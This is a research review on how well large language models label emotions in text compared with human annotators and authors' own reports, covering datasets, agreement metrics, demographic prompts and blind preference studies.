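# Large language models as emotion annotators: agreement with human labels and the effect of demographic prompts

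## Emotion labels, annotators and the ways a prompt can name a demographic group

Emotion annotation means assigning one or more emotion categories, or a numerical rating, to a piece of text. For example, an annotator might read "They cancelled my flight again" and record annoyance. Researchers use these labels to train and test software that recognises emotion in writing, for use in content moderation and therapeutic chatbots. For most of the field's history, the annotators were people, usually several per text, recruited into a laboratory or paid small sums through crowdsourcing websites. Large language models (LLMs), programs such as OpenAI's GPT-4 that learn from huge collections of text and follow instructions in ordinary language, can now do the same job more cheaply. Whether they do it well depends on what counts as a correct label, which is hard to settle for emotions.

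### Whose emotion the label describes

A text can have several correct emotion labels, depending on what the annotator is asked. *EmoBank* (Buechel and Hahn, 2022) illustrates this with the headline "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final". The journalist who wrote it may have felt little, while readers in Italy and France will have had strong and opposite feelings. An annotator could therefore label the writer's feeling, the feeling a reader perceives in the text, or the feeling the reader has. *Where are Emotions in Text?*, a doctoral thesis (Troiano, 2023), adds a fourth option for literary texts, the feeling of a character.

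Many projects ask annotators for the emotion the writer felt but collect the emotion the writer seems to feel, because annotators have only the text. A first-party label is the emotion that the writer of a text reports for it. A third-party label is the emotion that someone else, a person or a model, assigns to it. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "I love morning classes", which could express joy or, if the writer is being sarcastic, annoyance. The writer knows which, but everyone else has to guess, and the obvious guess can be wrong. In Troiano's collection, readers of one event description about a funeral chose sadness, but the writer had reported pride at having managed to organise it.

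How often the guess succeeds depends heavily on the emotion. For another collection, Troiano asked people to describe an event in which they had felt a given emotion, hid the emotion word, and had five other people guess it from the list of seven. All five chose the writer's emotion for 499 of the 1,001 English descriptions. They did so for 137 of the 143 descriptions of joy but only 23 of the 143 descriptions of shame, largely because readers took shame for guilt.

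First-party labels also have weaknesses. Li and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot check them. Troiano suspects that some writers, when asked to describe an event that had caused a particular emotion, wrote what they thought the researchers wanted to read.

Third-party labels vary between annotators. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a sarcastic Reddit comment that one annotator reads as amusement, another as annoyance and a third as neutral. None of them has necessarily made a mistake. Researchers call disagreement human label variation when it reflects real differences in interpretation and not only lapses of attention. A model's label can therefore differ from the human label and still be reasonable.

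### Four datasets

Experiments on LLM annotation often use four collections of labelled text. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on the first three.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Who supplied the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISEAR | About 7,700 descriptions of emotional events | 7 emotions, one per text | The people who lived through the events |
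| SemEval-2018 | About 10,900 English tweets | 11 emotions, any number per tweet | Crowdworkers |
| GoEmotions | 58,009 Reddit comments | 27 emotions plus neutral, one or more per comment | 82 raters in all, three or five per comment |
| EmoBank | 10,062 sentences from several genres | Ratings of valence, arousal and dominance | Crowdworkers, five for each of two perspectives |

ISEAR, the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions, came from a cross-cultural project on emotional experience with participants in 27 countries. Its categories are anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness and shame. It is the only one of the four datasets with first-party labels, meaning that the writers reported their own emotions. Agreement with the human label therefore means matching the writer's report on ISEAR, but matching the opinion of some readers on the other three.

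The SemEval-2018 tweets come from a shared task at a workshop on semantic evaluation. The organisers chose eleven emotions after a pilot annotation. They kept most of the usual basic emotions and added some that suit social media, such as optimism, pessimism and anticipation.

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) is the main dataset for fine-grained emotion categories, which go well beyond the six or so basic emotions. It separates annoyance, defined as mild anger or irritation, from anger, and grief from sadness. It also has many positive emotions, where the standard list of six has only joy. Three raters labelled each comment, and two more did so if no two of the first three chose the same emotion. Raters were told to mark the emotions the writer expressed, to choose only those they were reasonably confident about, and otherwise to choose neutral. They saw only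 the comment, not its author, its forum or the conversation around it.

All 82 GoEmotions raters were native English speakers from India, while Reddit's users lean young and male. The labels therefore record how a fairly small group of Indian readers understood short, slangy remarks, shown without context, from a rather different population. Demszky and colleagues list the raters' background among the dataset's likely biases. They also cite earlier research in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotions along largely the same dimensions. This finding gives some support to the categories, but it is much weaker evidence that an American reader would pick the same category for a given joke.

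Demszky and colleagues released every rater's individual choices for GoEmotions, but for their own experiments they dropped any label that only one rater had chosen, which left 93% of the comments. This matters for comparisons with models because much later work uses the cleaned version, which leaves out the hardest comments.

EmoBank's annotators rated each sentence from 1 to 5 on valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (controlled to in control), using small cartoon figures as a guide. Most of the sentences have no emotion category. Buechel and Hahn collected the ratings twice, with a different task each time. In one task, annotators rated how the author felt while writing. In the other, they rated how people in general would feel on reading the sentence and were told to set aside their own opinions and experiences, so neither set of ratings captures the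 annotator's own reaction.

Ratings from the average reader's perspective lay further from the neutral midpoint than those from the writer's perspective. They also correlated slightly better with the group average (0.634 against 0.605 across the three dimensions), although their typical distance from that average was larger (0.386 points against 0.335). Buechel and Hahn attributed the larger distance to the stronger ratings and concluded that the reader's perspective gives better data. Troiano cites the same two researchers as finding that annotators agree more when they take the writer's perspective, but the alternative there was to report one's personal reaction, so the two findings can both be true. In EmoBank, annotators taking the writer's perspective also received hints, for example that capital letters and swearing often indicate high arousal, so their ratings partly reflect those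 hints.

### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Suppose people and a model label the same 100 comments. The people mark 20 as annoyance, the model marks 30, and 15 comments get that label from both.

| | Model: annoyance | Model: not annoyance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: annoyance | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| People: not annoyance | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the model's annoyance labels that the people also gave, here 15 out of 30, or 0.50. Recall is the share of the people's annoyance labels that the model found, here 15 out of 20, or 0.75. This model finds most of the annoyance but applies the label too often. F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum, which gives 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60.

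Raw agreement counts every comment on which the model and the people agree, including the 65 that neither marked. That gives 80 out of 100, or 0.80. This score is misleading, because a model that never used the label annoyance would also score 0.80 by agreeing with the people on the 80 comments they left unmarked.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If both sides had labelled at random but kept their overall rates, they would both say "annoyance" on 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of comments and both say "not annoyance" on 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.62. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was available beyond chance:

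kappa = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The model that never says "annoyance" gets exactly 0.

Troiano describes a known weakness of kappa with rare labels. When nearly all the texts fall on one side, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements lower the score sharply. If the people and the model each mark 2 comments out of 100 as grief but have only 1 in common, they disagree on two comments. Yet kappa is about 0.49, hardly better than in the annoyance example, where they disagreed on twenty. Emotion labels are often this lopsided. In GoEmotions, admiration is 30 times as frequent as grief.

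For a whole label set, researchers often report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, which gives rare and common categories equal weight. Demszky and colleagues trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on their human labels and got a macro F1 of 0.46, with an F1 of 0.86 for gratitude and 0.00 for grief. When they merged the labels into six basic emotions plus neutral, the macro F1 rose to 0.64. Scores from datasets with different label sets are therefore not comparable, and a low macro F1 on 28 labels may reflect confusion between similar emotions.

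Precision and recall treat one set of labels as the reference. F1 and kappa are the same whichever set is the reference. None of these four measures shows which labels are correct. When third-party labels are the reference, an annoyance label from the model that is counted as false may be one that different raters would have given. For numerical ratings such as EmoBank's, researchers use correlation or the average size of the error instead.

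### Three kinds of demographic prompt

A prompt for emotion annotation usually contains the text, a list of permitted labels and some instructions. Niu and colleagues based theirs on the instructions that human annotators had received. It opened by telling GPT-4 that it was "an emotionally-intelligent and empathetic agent", a kind of persona that names no demographic group. A model is unconditioned if its prompt contains no demographic information, and the labels from an unconditioned model are the baseline for the rest of this report.

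Demographic prompting means adding attributes such as gender, age or race to that prompt. These attributes can describe different people, so the question put to the model changes depending on whom "a 22-year-old woman" refers to. The illustrative wordings below are all for the post "My manager gave my project to a colleague."

| Kind of prompt | Sample wording | What a correct response would match |
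|---|---|---|
| Author profile | "A 22-year-old woman wrote this post. Which emotions does she express?" | The emotions this particular author reports |
| Experiencer persona | "A manager gives a 22-year-old woman's project to a colleague. What would she feel?" | The emotions that women of that age report in that situation |
| Annotator persona | "You are a 22-year-old woman who labels posts for a study. Which emotions does the writer express?" | The labels that women of that age give to the same post |

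With an author profile, the right answer is what the author felt, and adding her age to the prompt does not change it. The added detail can only help the model guess, for instance by shifting the odds that "I love morning classes" is sarcastic. A fair test needs first-party labels from many authors and compares how often the model matches them with and without the profile. Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind with the authors' age, gender and race.

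An experiencer persona does not correspond to a single real person. Women aged 22 who lose a project to a colleague will feel different emotions, so the correct response is a distribution of emotions, or at best the most common one. Checking it would require surveying many people from each group about the same event. ISEAR covers 27 countries but cannot be used directly for this, because each description records one person's event with one person's label. Without such survey data, a researcher can see that a model assigns sadness to women and anger to men for the same event, but not how far these answers differ from what women and men report.

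When people write about their own experiences, the author and the experiencer are the same person, so author profiles and experiencer personas are easy to confuse. But if a woman writes "My brother lost his job", the author profile describes her, and an experiencer persona could describe her brother.

An annotator persona assigns the demographic group to the reader of the text and doesn't describe the writer. A correct response would match the labels that real annotators from that group chose for the same text, so checking it requires each annotator's labels and demographics. GoEmotions includes individual labels, but its raters all come from one country, so it can't be used to compare nationalities. Members of a group also disagree with each other, so researchers have to decide whether the model should match the group's majority label or its distribution of labels.

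How much real groups differ also matters. If women and men label a text alike, a model that labels it differently when prompted as a woman and as a man is wrong about at least one group.

### How far human labels depend on the annotator

Researchers have found mostly small differences, and some studies have found none. *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) compared men's and women's labels on four language tasks, including rating news headlines for six emotions. The men appeared to give more ratings close to zero, meaning no emotion. But gaps as large as this often appeared when the annotators were repeatedly shuffled into arbitrary groups, so the difference was not statistically significant for any of the six emotions. Women also did not agree reliably more with other women than with men.

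This null result is weak evidence about emotions, because only three men and three women had rated the headlines. Six people can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the split by gender would have a one-in-ten chance of producing the widest gap even if gender had no effect. Biester and colleagues found one significant difference, in a much larger pool of 736 men and 744 women who rated sentiment (how positive or negative a text is). Men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often, and women chose neutral and the extremes more often.

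The clearest evidence of an effect also comes from sentiment ratings. In *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, Ding, You and colleagues (2022) had 886 American crowdworkers rate 500 short video clips on a seven-point scale, as full clips or as text, sound or picture alone. Older annotators gave more positive ratings, by about 0.0045 points per year of age, or less than a fifth of a point over forty years. Gender made a difference of 0.066 points. Both effects were statistically significant, and neither varied significantly between text and the other formats. Although the effects were small, the accuracy of existing sentiment classifiers varied by up to 4.9 percentage points when Ding and colleagues scored them against labels from different subgroups. Presumably many clips are close to the boundary between positive and negative, where a slight shift in rating changes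 the label.

Troiano's thesis has the most detailed figures for emotion categories. For each of 1,200 event descriptions, five readers guessed what the writer had felt, and Troiano measured how well pairs of readers agreed. Pairs of women reached an F1 of 0.52, mixed pairs 0.48 and pairs of men 0.45. Readers within seven years of each other in age agreed slightly more than those further apart (0.51 against 0.48). These gender and age differences were significant, but sharing an ethnicity or a level of education made no significant difference to agreement on emotion labels.

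Pairs of men agreed less than mixed pairs, so the gender figures do not show that people of the same gender read emotion alike. The simpler reading is that the women in this sample agreed more with readers of both genders. Pairs of readers who reported similar levels of disgust just before the task reached 0.51, and pairs whose levels differed reached 0.42, a wider gap than any that Troiano found for gender or age.

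Readers can agree with one another and still be wrong about what the author felt. Li and colleagues found that annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race judged the author's emotions slightly more accurately. But group averages are a poor guide to the individual annotator. Inoshita and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier research that group demographics do not fully explain differences between individuals.

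Going by these figures, a model that labels ordinary posts first as a woman and then as a man should give nearly the same answers both times, and large changes would exaggerate any real difference. Demographics may matter more when the text is about the groups themselves. Biester and colleagues note that much of the research that did find demographic effects dealt with racism, hate speech and toxicity, where only some annotators belong to the group under attack.

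## GPT-4's labels against the original human labels, judged by other people

*From Text to Emotion* (Niu, Jaiswal and Mower Provost, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 500 texts from each of ISEAR, SemEval-2018, GoEmotions and EmoBank, giving it instructions but no labelled examples. When the researchers showed people the original human labels and GPT-4's without saying which were which, people mostly preferred GPT-4's. The researchers also ran the usual test, which scores a model's labels against those already in the dataset, and compared GPT-4 with BERT trained on each dataset's human labels. On macro F1, GPT-4 was slightly ahead of BERT on ISEAR, slightly behind on SemEval-2018 and far behind on GoEmotions. People preferred GPT-4's labels most often on GoEmotions, where its score was worst.

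OpenAI replaced GPT-4 long ago, so its scores are now only of historical interest. The puzzle still matters because researchers keep comparing new models with the same human labels, as Inoshita and colleagues did in 2026 with GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

### How human labels can understate a model

A model scored against human labels is rewarded for repeating the annotators' mistakes. If annotators mislabel 20 texts out of 100, a model that labels all 100 correctly will match them on only 80. Another model, trained on the same annotators' work, might match 70 of their correct labels and 15 of their wrong ones. It would score 85 and rank higher, although it labelled at most 75 texts correctly.

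*From Text to Emotion* trained one copy of BERT on the human labels of GoEmotions and another on GPT-4's labels for the same comments. The copy trained on human labels got a macro F1 of 0.486 against human test labels and 0.304 against GPT-4's. The copy trained on GPT-4's labels got 0.343 against human labels and 0.517 against GPT-4's. Each scored much higher on labels from its own source, so part of BERT's lead over GPT-4 in matching human labels probably came from learning the annotators' conventions, such as where annoyance ends and anger begins. These scores don't show whose conventions are better.

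GPT-4 scored low on GoEmotions because of low precision. It found the human labels slightly more often than BERT did (average recall of 0.485 against 0.469), but it added many labels that the annotators had not chosen.

On EmoBank, GPT-4's valence ratings correlated much better with the human averages than BERT's did (0.764 against 0.321), but they were further from those averages (by a mean of 0.645 points against 0.442). GPT-4 gave whole numbers and used the ends of the scale, while the averaged human ratings clustered near the middle.

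### The blind vote

In the first blind test, four students at the University of Michigan chose between GPT-4's labels and the original human labels on texts where the two sets had no labels in common. Two students judged each text. They preferred GPT-4's labels on 62.3% of the ISEAR texts, 68.2% of the SemEval-2018 texts and 71.1% of the GoEmotions texts.

Niu and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale in December 2024. They drew 500 texts each from ISEAR, SemEval-2018 and GoEmotions, favouring rare emotions in the two multi-label datasets. They then dropped the 43 texts that GPT-4 had refused to label under its content policy and every text whose GPT-4 and dataset labels were identical. That left 990 of the 1,500.

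The evaluators were 59 native speakers of American English, recruited online and living in the United States. For each text, they said whether they felt confident naming the emotion. They then rated each set of labels from 1 to 7 for how accurately it reflected the writer's emotion, and picked the set they agreed with more. Nearly every text went to three people, for 2,948 evaluations in all. The average evaluator spent about 25 seconds on a text.

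GPT-4's labels received 62% of the votes. Of the 59 evaluators, 53 chose GPT-4's labels more often than the human ones, three chose the human ones more often and three split evenly. Evaluators gave 15.1% of GPT-4's labels a rating of 3 or below, which Niu and colleagues count as inaccurate, compared with 24.3% of the human labels. They rated 29.8% of GPT-4's labels totally accurate, compared with 19.2% of the human ones.

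| | ISEAR | SemEval-2018 | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion categories, including neutral | 7 | 11 | 28 |
| GPT-4's macro F1 against the dataset's labels | 0.739 | 0.511 | 0.375 |
| BERT's macro F1 against the dataset's labels | 0.726 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| Preference for GPT-4, four students | 62.3% | 68.2% | 71.1% |
| Preference for GPT-4, 59 evaluators | 60.7% | 58.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4's labels rated inaccurate by the 59 | 19.2% | 15.8% | 14.1% |
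| Dataset's labels rated inaccurate by the 59 | 23.8% | 25.0% | 25.2% |

Evaluators rated about three-quarters of the human labels at or above the midpoint of the scale, even on these disputed texts.

### Where the lead was larger and smaller

Niu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's lead was largest on GoEmotions because long lists of labels are difficult for people but not for GPT-4. Their follow-up experiment found that a long list is more work for people, but it did not show that their labels get worse. Separate groups of annotators labeled the same GoEmotions comments from a list of either 11 or 30 emotions. Those with the longer list took about 25 seconds per comment instead of 18 and found the task more mentally demanding, but they also felt more confident and less restricted by the options.

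The ratings also don't fully fit the explanation that people make many more mistakes when choosing from longer lists of emotions. Evaluators should then have rated the human labels clearly worse on GoEmotions, but the share they rated inaccurate was nearly the same as on the other datasets, while GPT-4's share was lower. ISEAR is also a poor comparison because its labels came from the writers rather than from annotators choosing from a list. And GPT-4's lead was smaller on SemEval-2018, which has 11 emotions, than on ISEAR, which has seven.

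A long list helps an annotator who uses it well, because it is more likely to contain a word that fits. The students in the first study also compared GPT-4's choices from the list with descriptions it had written freely. They preferred the free descriptions on 65.4% of the ISEAR texts and 73.8% of the SemEval-2018 texts, but on only 55.2% of the GoEmotions texts, where the list included most of what GPT-4 would have written.

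GoEmotions also differs from the other datasets in that its raters were Indian while the evaluators were American, which could explain the result. The evaluators may have preferred some of GPT-4's labels because they matched an American reading of American slang. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the length of the list.

Niu and colleagues examined which kinds of text made people more or less likely to prefer GPT-4's labels. They measured 78 features of each text, mostly the frequency of different types of word. They kept the ten that differed most between the texts where a majority preferred GPT-4's labels and the rest, and used those to predict the outcome. People were less likely to prefer GPT-4's labels for texts with more question words, prepositions, references to the future or "@" mentions of other users. They were more likely to prefer them for texts with more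 impersonal pronouns, such as "it". The researchers connect these results with earlier findings that language models handle time and unstated social cues poorly.

This evidence is weak because choosing ten of 78 features and then testing them on the same texts makes chance patterns look significant. Mentions with "@" are also common on Twitter, so that feature may just mark texts from SemEval-2018, where GPT-4's lead was smallest.

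### What the 62% covers

The vote left out every text on which GPT-4 and the dataset gave the same labels. On ISEAR these were about three-quarters of the texts that GPT-4 agreed to label. Spread over all of those texts, the result is less dramatic: identical labels on about 74%, a vote for GPT-4 on 16% and a vote for the writer's own label on 10%. On SemEval-2018 and GoEmotions the two sources differed on about nine texts in ten, but "anger" against "anger, annoyance" was enough to count as a difference. (The paper's counts for the three datasets are 124, 438 and 438, which add up to 1,000 and not 990, so these shares are approximate.)

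Disputed texts are also likely to be harder than average. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 13 models on a range of annotation tasks, each with three human annotators. In the studies with more reliable human labels, a model's agreement with one annotator averaged about 0.89 when the other two agreed with each other, and 0.66 when they did not.

The evaluators also often disagreed with each other. When three of them felt confident about a text, all three preferred the same labels only 40.5% of the time. If each had independently picked GPT-4's labels at random 62% of the time, all three would have agreed 29% of the time. So the text did influence their choices, but not strongly. Both sets of labels must have been defensible on many texts, though nearly all the evaluators modestly favoured GPT-4's. The result therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 was right on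 62% of the texts and the original labels on 38%.

ISEAR shows most clearly why evaluators' preference for a label doesn't establish its accuracy. Its human labels were the writers' own reports of what they felt, yet evaluators judging the writers' emotions chose GPT-4's label over the writer's in 60.7% of votes. Either the evaluators were usually wrong about these texts, or the writers' reports are unreliable. Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) point out a weakness of the reports in *Fluent but Unfeeling*: ISEAR's participants had to describe experiences for seven preset emotions, which leaves little room for mixed feelings. But the evaluators didn't know this. Like GPT-4, they had only the text, so this kind of vote favors whichever label the text most obviously suggests. Settling what a writer felt requires labels from the writers themselves, which Li and colleagues collected.

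Seeing a finished label might also make people too ready to accept it, though this effect may be small. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's emotion and sentiment labels on 40 texts and agreed with 70–80% of them. When they labelled texts without seeing the model's answers, agreement was only slightly lower.

The conventional score is still a doubtful measure of GPT-4's accuracy. If American readers often prefer GPT-4's label to the dataset's, then a mismatch with the dataset is weak evidence that GPT-4 made a mistake. But the vote does not show that GPT-4's labels are correct, because it only replaces the original annotators' opinion with that of other readers.

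### Blind tests since then

The closest repeat with a newer model used dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*. In *MELT*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o relabel about 8,800 lines, giving it the text, the speaker's name and the episode number. It changed nearly half of the original human labels. Twenty people then watched the clips and chose between the old and new labels without knowing the source. Overall they preferred GPT-4o's, with over 70% in favour for anger and surprise but no clear lead for fear and sadness. The result is more impressive because the judges could hear the actors and GPT-4o could not. However, there is a lot of writing about *Friends* online, so GPT-4o may have used knowledge of the scenes that it would not have for a stranger's post.

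In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked six of their colleagues, all young male student researchers, to choose between SemEval-2018's original labels and those of a later version of GPT-4. The six chose GPT-4's labels in 28 of 60 judgements. This result does not support the 58.2% that Niu and colleagues found on the same dataset, but 60 judgements are too few to contradict it.

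The same researchers then tried a stricter method, putting the text and its human label among the examples in the prompt and asking GPT-4 to label that text again. GPT-4 could easily have copied the label, so a different answer signals strong disagreement. When GPT-4 changed the label, the judges preferred its version 41 to 15. In a separate check, they found only 4 of 30 human labels that GPT-4 had changed reasonable, compared with 25 of 30 that it had copied. This suggests that blind votes favour the model largely because datasets contain some plainly bad labels. Where the human label is at least plausible, the model's advantage may be small or absent.

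Results for related tasks fit that reading. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), three of the paper's co-authors compared a model's empathy scores with crowdworkers' scores without knowing which were which, and at least two of the three preferred the model's score for 18 of 20 essays. But these were the 20 essays with the largest disagreements, where a careless crowdworker is a likely cause. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) used pairs of texts that a model and the original human annotations had ranked in opposite orders. Four blind annotators called some pairs ties and agreed with the model on all but one of the others.

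Some checks on newer models compare their labels with those of other models instead of asking people to judge them. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash labelled 705 client turns in counselling conversations. Any two of them chose the same emotion 65–70% of the time, with a kappa between 0.62 and 0.68, and the researchers then used GPT-5.6 Luna for all ten of their datasets. Such agreement shows little beyond consistency. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), three open-weight models all agreed on 85.2% of passages, but their majority label matched that of three people on only 58.1%. Even where the models were unanimous, the match rose only to 65.8%. Current models would probably do no worse than GPT-4 in a blind vote, but agreement among models is not a substitute for that test.

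### Anger, sadness and other one-way differences

On ISEAR, Niu and colleagues found 260 texts that the dataset marks as anger and GPT-4 labelled as sadness, but only 27 the other way round. ISEAR has roughly 1,100 texts per emotion, so GPT-4 labelled about a quarter of the anger texts as sadness. Scattered mistakes should run about equally in both directions and so cancel out in a count of emotions, but this difference moves a net 233 texts from the anger total to the sadness total.

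SemEval-2018 showed the same lean from anger to sadness, but on GoEmotions the two numbers were closer and the direction reversed. Niu and colleagues do not settle on a cause. One possibility is that the labels mean different things in different datasets, a problem that *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) examines. GoEmotions has separate labels for annoyance, disappointment and grief, so its "anger" and "sadness" are narrower than ISEAR's. The ISEAR label also records what the writer felt, and a person who was furious about a betrayal may describe it in words that sound sad.

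In the first study's sample of 500 ISEAR texts, GPT-4 showed a similar imbalance between guilt and shame, labelling 18 reports of guilt as shame and 3 reports of shame as guilt. The human readers in Troiano's collection mostly made the opposite error, mistaking shame for guilt, but they read different texts.

Later models also mislabel anger, but usually as emotions other than sadness. In the training portion of the *Friends* dialogue, GPT-4o reduced the number of lines labelled as anger from 852 to 464, mostly by relabelling them as surprise. In *TEMPER* (2026), a study of how emotional wording affects quantitative reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 44% of the anger texts as disgust. Human annotators did so for 3 of 20 texts (15%), and anger was the hardest emotion to identify for both the model and the annotators. A correction designed for one model and dataset, such as changing some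 sadness labels back to anger, could therefore make the labels worse on another.

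## Human and model labels checked against what the author reported

Li and colleagues asked social media users to label the emotions in their own posts, then compared those labels with labels from other people and five language models. The models agreed with the users' own labels more often than other people did, but agreement was low for both. On the 28 GoEmotions categories, the models' macro F1 was 0.40.

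### 729 posts labelled by their authors

Li and colleagues recruited 123 adults in the United States through a crowdsourcing platform, aiming for balance by gender (men and women), age (three groups between 18 and 59) and race (Asian, Black and White). Participants uploaded screenshots of posts they had written in the past 12 months and ticked every emotion they believed each post expressed. This produced 729 usable posts, of which 44% contained only text and the rest also had images.

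Six other people labelled each post from the same screenshots. Three of them shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author on at least two of these. Five models in common use in 2024 also labelled the screenshots, with matching instructions: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Li and colleagues pooled the labels by majority vote, so an emotion generally counted if at least two of the three people in a group, or at least three of the five models, chose it.

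| | Precision | Recall | Macro F1, 28 categories | Macro F1, 7 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Annotators who shared the author's demographics | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Annotators who did not | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

For both people and models, agreement with the emotions the author reported ranged from a Cohen's kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

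The right-hand column gives the scores after Li and colleagues merged the 28 categories into seven broad ones, so that a reader who chose joy where the author had chosen excitement would count as correct. All the scores rose but stayed low, so confusion between similar emotions explains only part of the mismatch. Readers and models also often chose an emotion outside the author's broad category.

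### Where the models' lead came from

The models found half of the emotions the authors reported, and the human annotators found less than a third. Precision was almost the same for both. One reason the models found more is that they assigned more labels. Adding up the paper's label frequencies, which omit annoyance, gives about 3.5 labels per post for the models, 2.3 for the authors, 1.8 for annotators who shared the author's demographics and 1.6 for those who did not. The models marked joy on 33% of posts and realization on 28%, while the authors marked joy on 18% and realization on under 10%.

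But the models' precision was no lower than the people's, so over-labelling alone doesn't explain their lead.

The voting rule may explain some of the gap. People disagreed with each other more than the models did, and the vote discarded any correct label that only one of three people chose. Annotators who shared the author's demographics had an average recall of 0.39 when scored individually. That figure averages over posts and annotators, while the 0.29 in the table averages over emotions, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that the gap between a model and an individual annotator is smaller than it appears in the table.

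The precision and recall figures conflict in both the published paper and the preprint. In the post-by-post comparison with people, the models' median recall is 0.33 and their median precision is 0.67. A later passage gives a precision of 0.333 and a recall of 0.667 for the same models with the post author's demographics added to the prompt, and describes these scores as similar to those without demographics. The first pair is probably swapped. The macro averages also have recall above precision, and the significance tests found no difference in precision between the models and the demographically matched annotators, which would be very odd if the medians were really 0.67 and 0.25.

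Annotators who shared the author's demographics did as well as the models, or better, on grief, sadness and curiosity. The grief result depends on few posts, since authors chose grief for only about 25 of the 729. The human annotators and the models all did badly on realization, relief and neutral. The models could hardly have done well on neutral, because they assigned it to only 1% of posts, while authors chose it for 6%.

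### Why outsiders missed the author's emotion

Two members of the research team read the posts with the best and worst matches. The best-matched posts expressed the emotion explicitly, with "happy" in posts the author had labelled joy, "thank you" for gratitude, and a direct question for confusion. The worst-matched posts were more varied, but the team noticed some recurring causes of the mismatches.

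Some posts had almost no emotional wording. In their preprint, Li and colleagues give the example of a post introducing a pet dove called Toki. The person who wrote the post labelled it love, excitement and optimism. A reader can guess that someone who posts pictures of a new pet is fond of it, but not that this person felt optimistic.

Other posts depended on context outside the screenshot. Many came from Reddit, and neither people nor models saw the name of the forum or the comments the author was replying to. Sometimes only the author knew the missing context, and seeing the rest of the conversation would not have helped.

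Authors also chose neutral for posts that outsiders found emotional. One author advised a stranger about a partner's personality type, suggesting a little space and ending with "Best of luck to you." The author labeled the post neutral, while the outside label was caring and optimism. The outside label is a fair description of the words, but the author may have felt nothing in particular while giving routine advice. The reverse happened in the customer service conversations of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), where annotators read some messages as neutral although the participants had reported annoyance.

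Another mismatch, however, is hard to defend on any reading of the post. The author described being emotionally numb and having few people to talk to except a therapist, and reported embarrassment and sadness, but the outside label was approval.

Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, measured how much the missing context matters. They collected 7,200 posts with text and images from 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland, who labelled the main emotion and described the event behind each post. For 1,440 of the posts, three readers guessed both. Bagdon and colleagues then sorted the guesses by how closely the reader's description of the event resembled the author's. Readers' macro F1 for the emotion was 0.34 in the quarter with the least similar descriptions and 0.61 in the quarter with the most similar.

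This is a correlation, and clearly written posts probably make both the event and the emotion easier to guess. But a second test supports the same conclusion. A model trained and tested on the authors' descriptions of the events scored 0.60, compared with 0.51 for one that used the posts, even though the researchers had removed the emotion words from the descriptions. So the posts leave out information that would help. Most of the error remained even with the descriptions, because two people can feel differently about the same event.

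Readers in this study agreed with each other (0.57) more than with what the author reported (0.47). They often formed the same wrong impression, so adding readers helps little. The majority vote of three readers scored 0.48 against the author's report.

Bagdon and colleagues found a much smaller gap between people and models than Li and colleagues did. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model with no training on the task, scored 0.49, about the same as the readers' vote. Their best model, which was trained on other authors' labels, scored 0.51, significantly better than individual readers but not significantly better than the vote. The gap may have been smaller because only the main emotion of each post counted, so assigning several labels brought no advantage. A larger model might also have done better.

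### Is the author's report a sound standard?

The argument for self-report is that only the person feeling an emotion has access to it. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) argue that emotions are best described by the person experiencing them, in their natural environment.

Authors' labels also usually make sense to other people. Li and colleagues checked theirs for clear mismatches with the post and flagged 9.2% as spurious. Malko, Paris and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstrating the Reliability of Self-Annotated Emotion Data*, studied Vent, a social media platform whose users tag their own posts with an emotion. According to *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), Malko and colleagues concluded that the tags are indicative of the emotion in the text. Such checks can catch careless labelling, but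 they rely on outside readers' judgment. Li and colleagues kept the flagged labels in their analysis because a label that looks wrong may reflect something the author knew and the readers did not.

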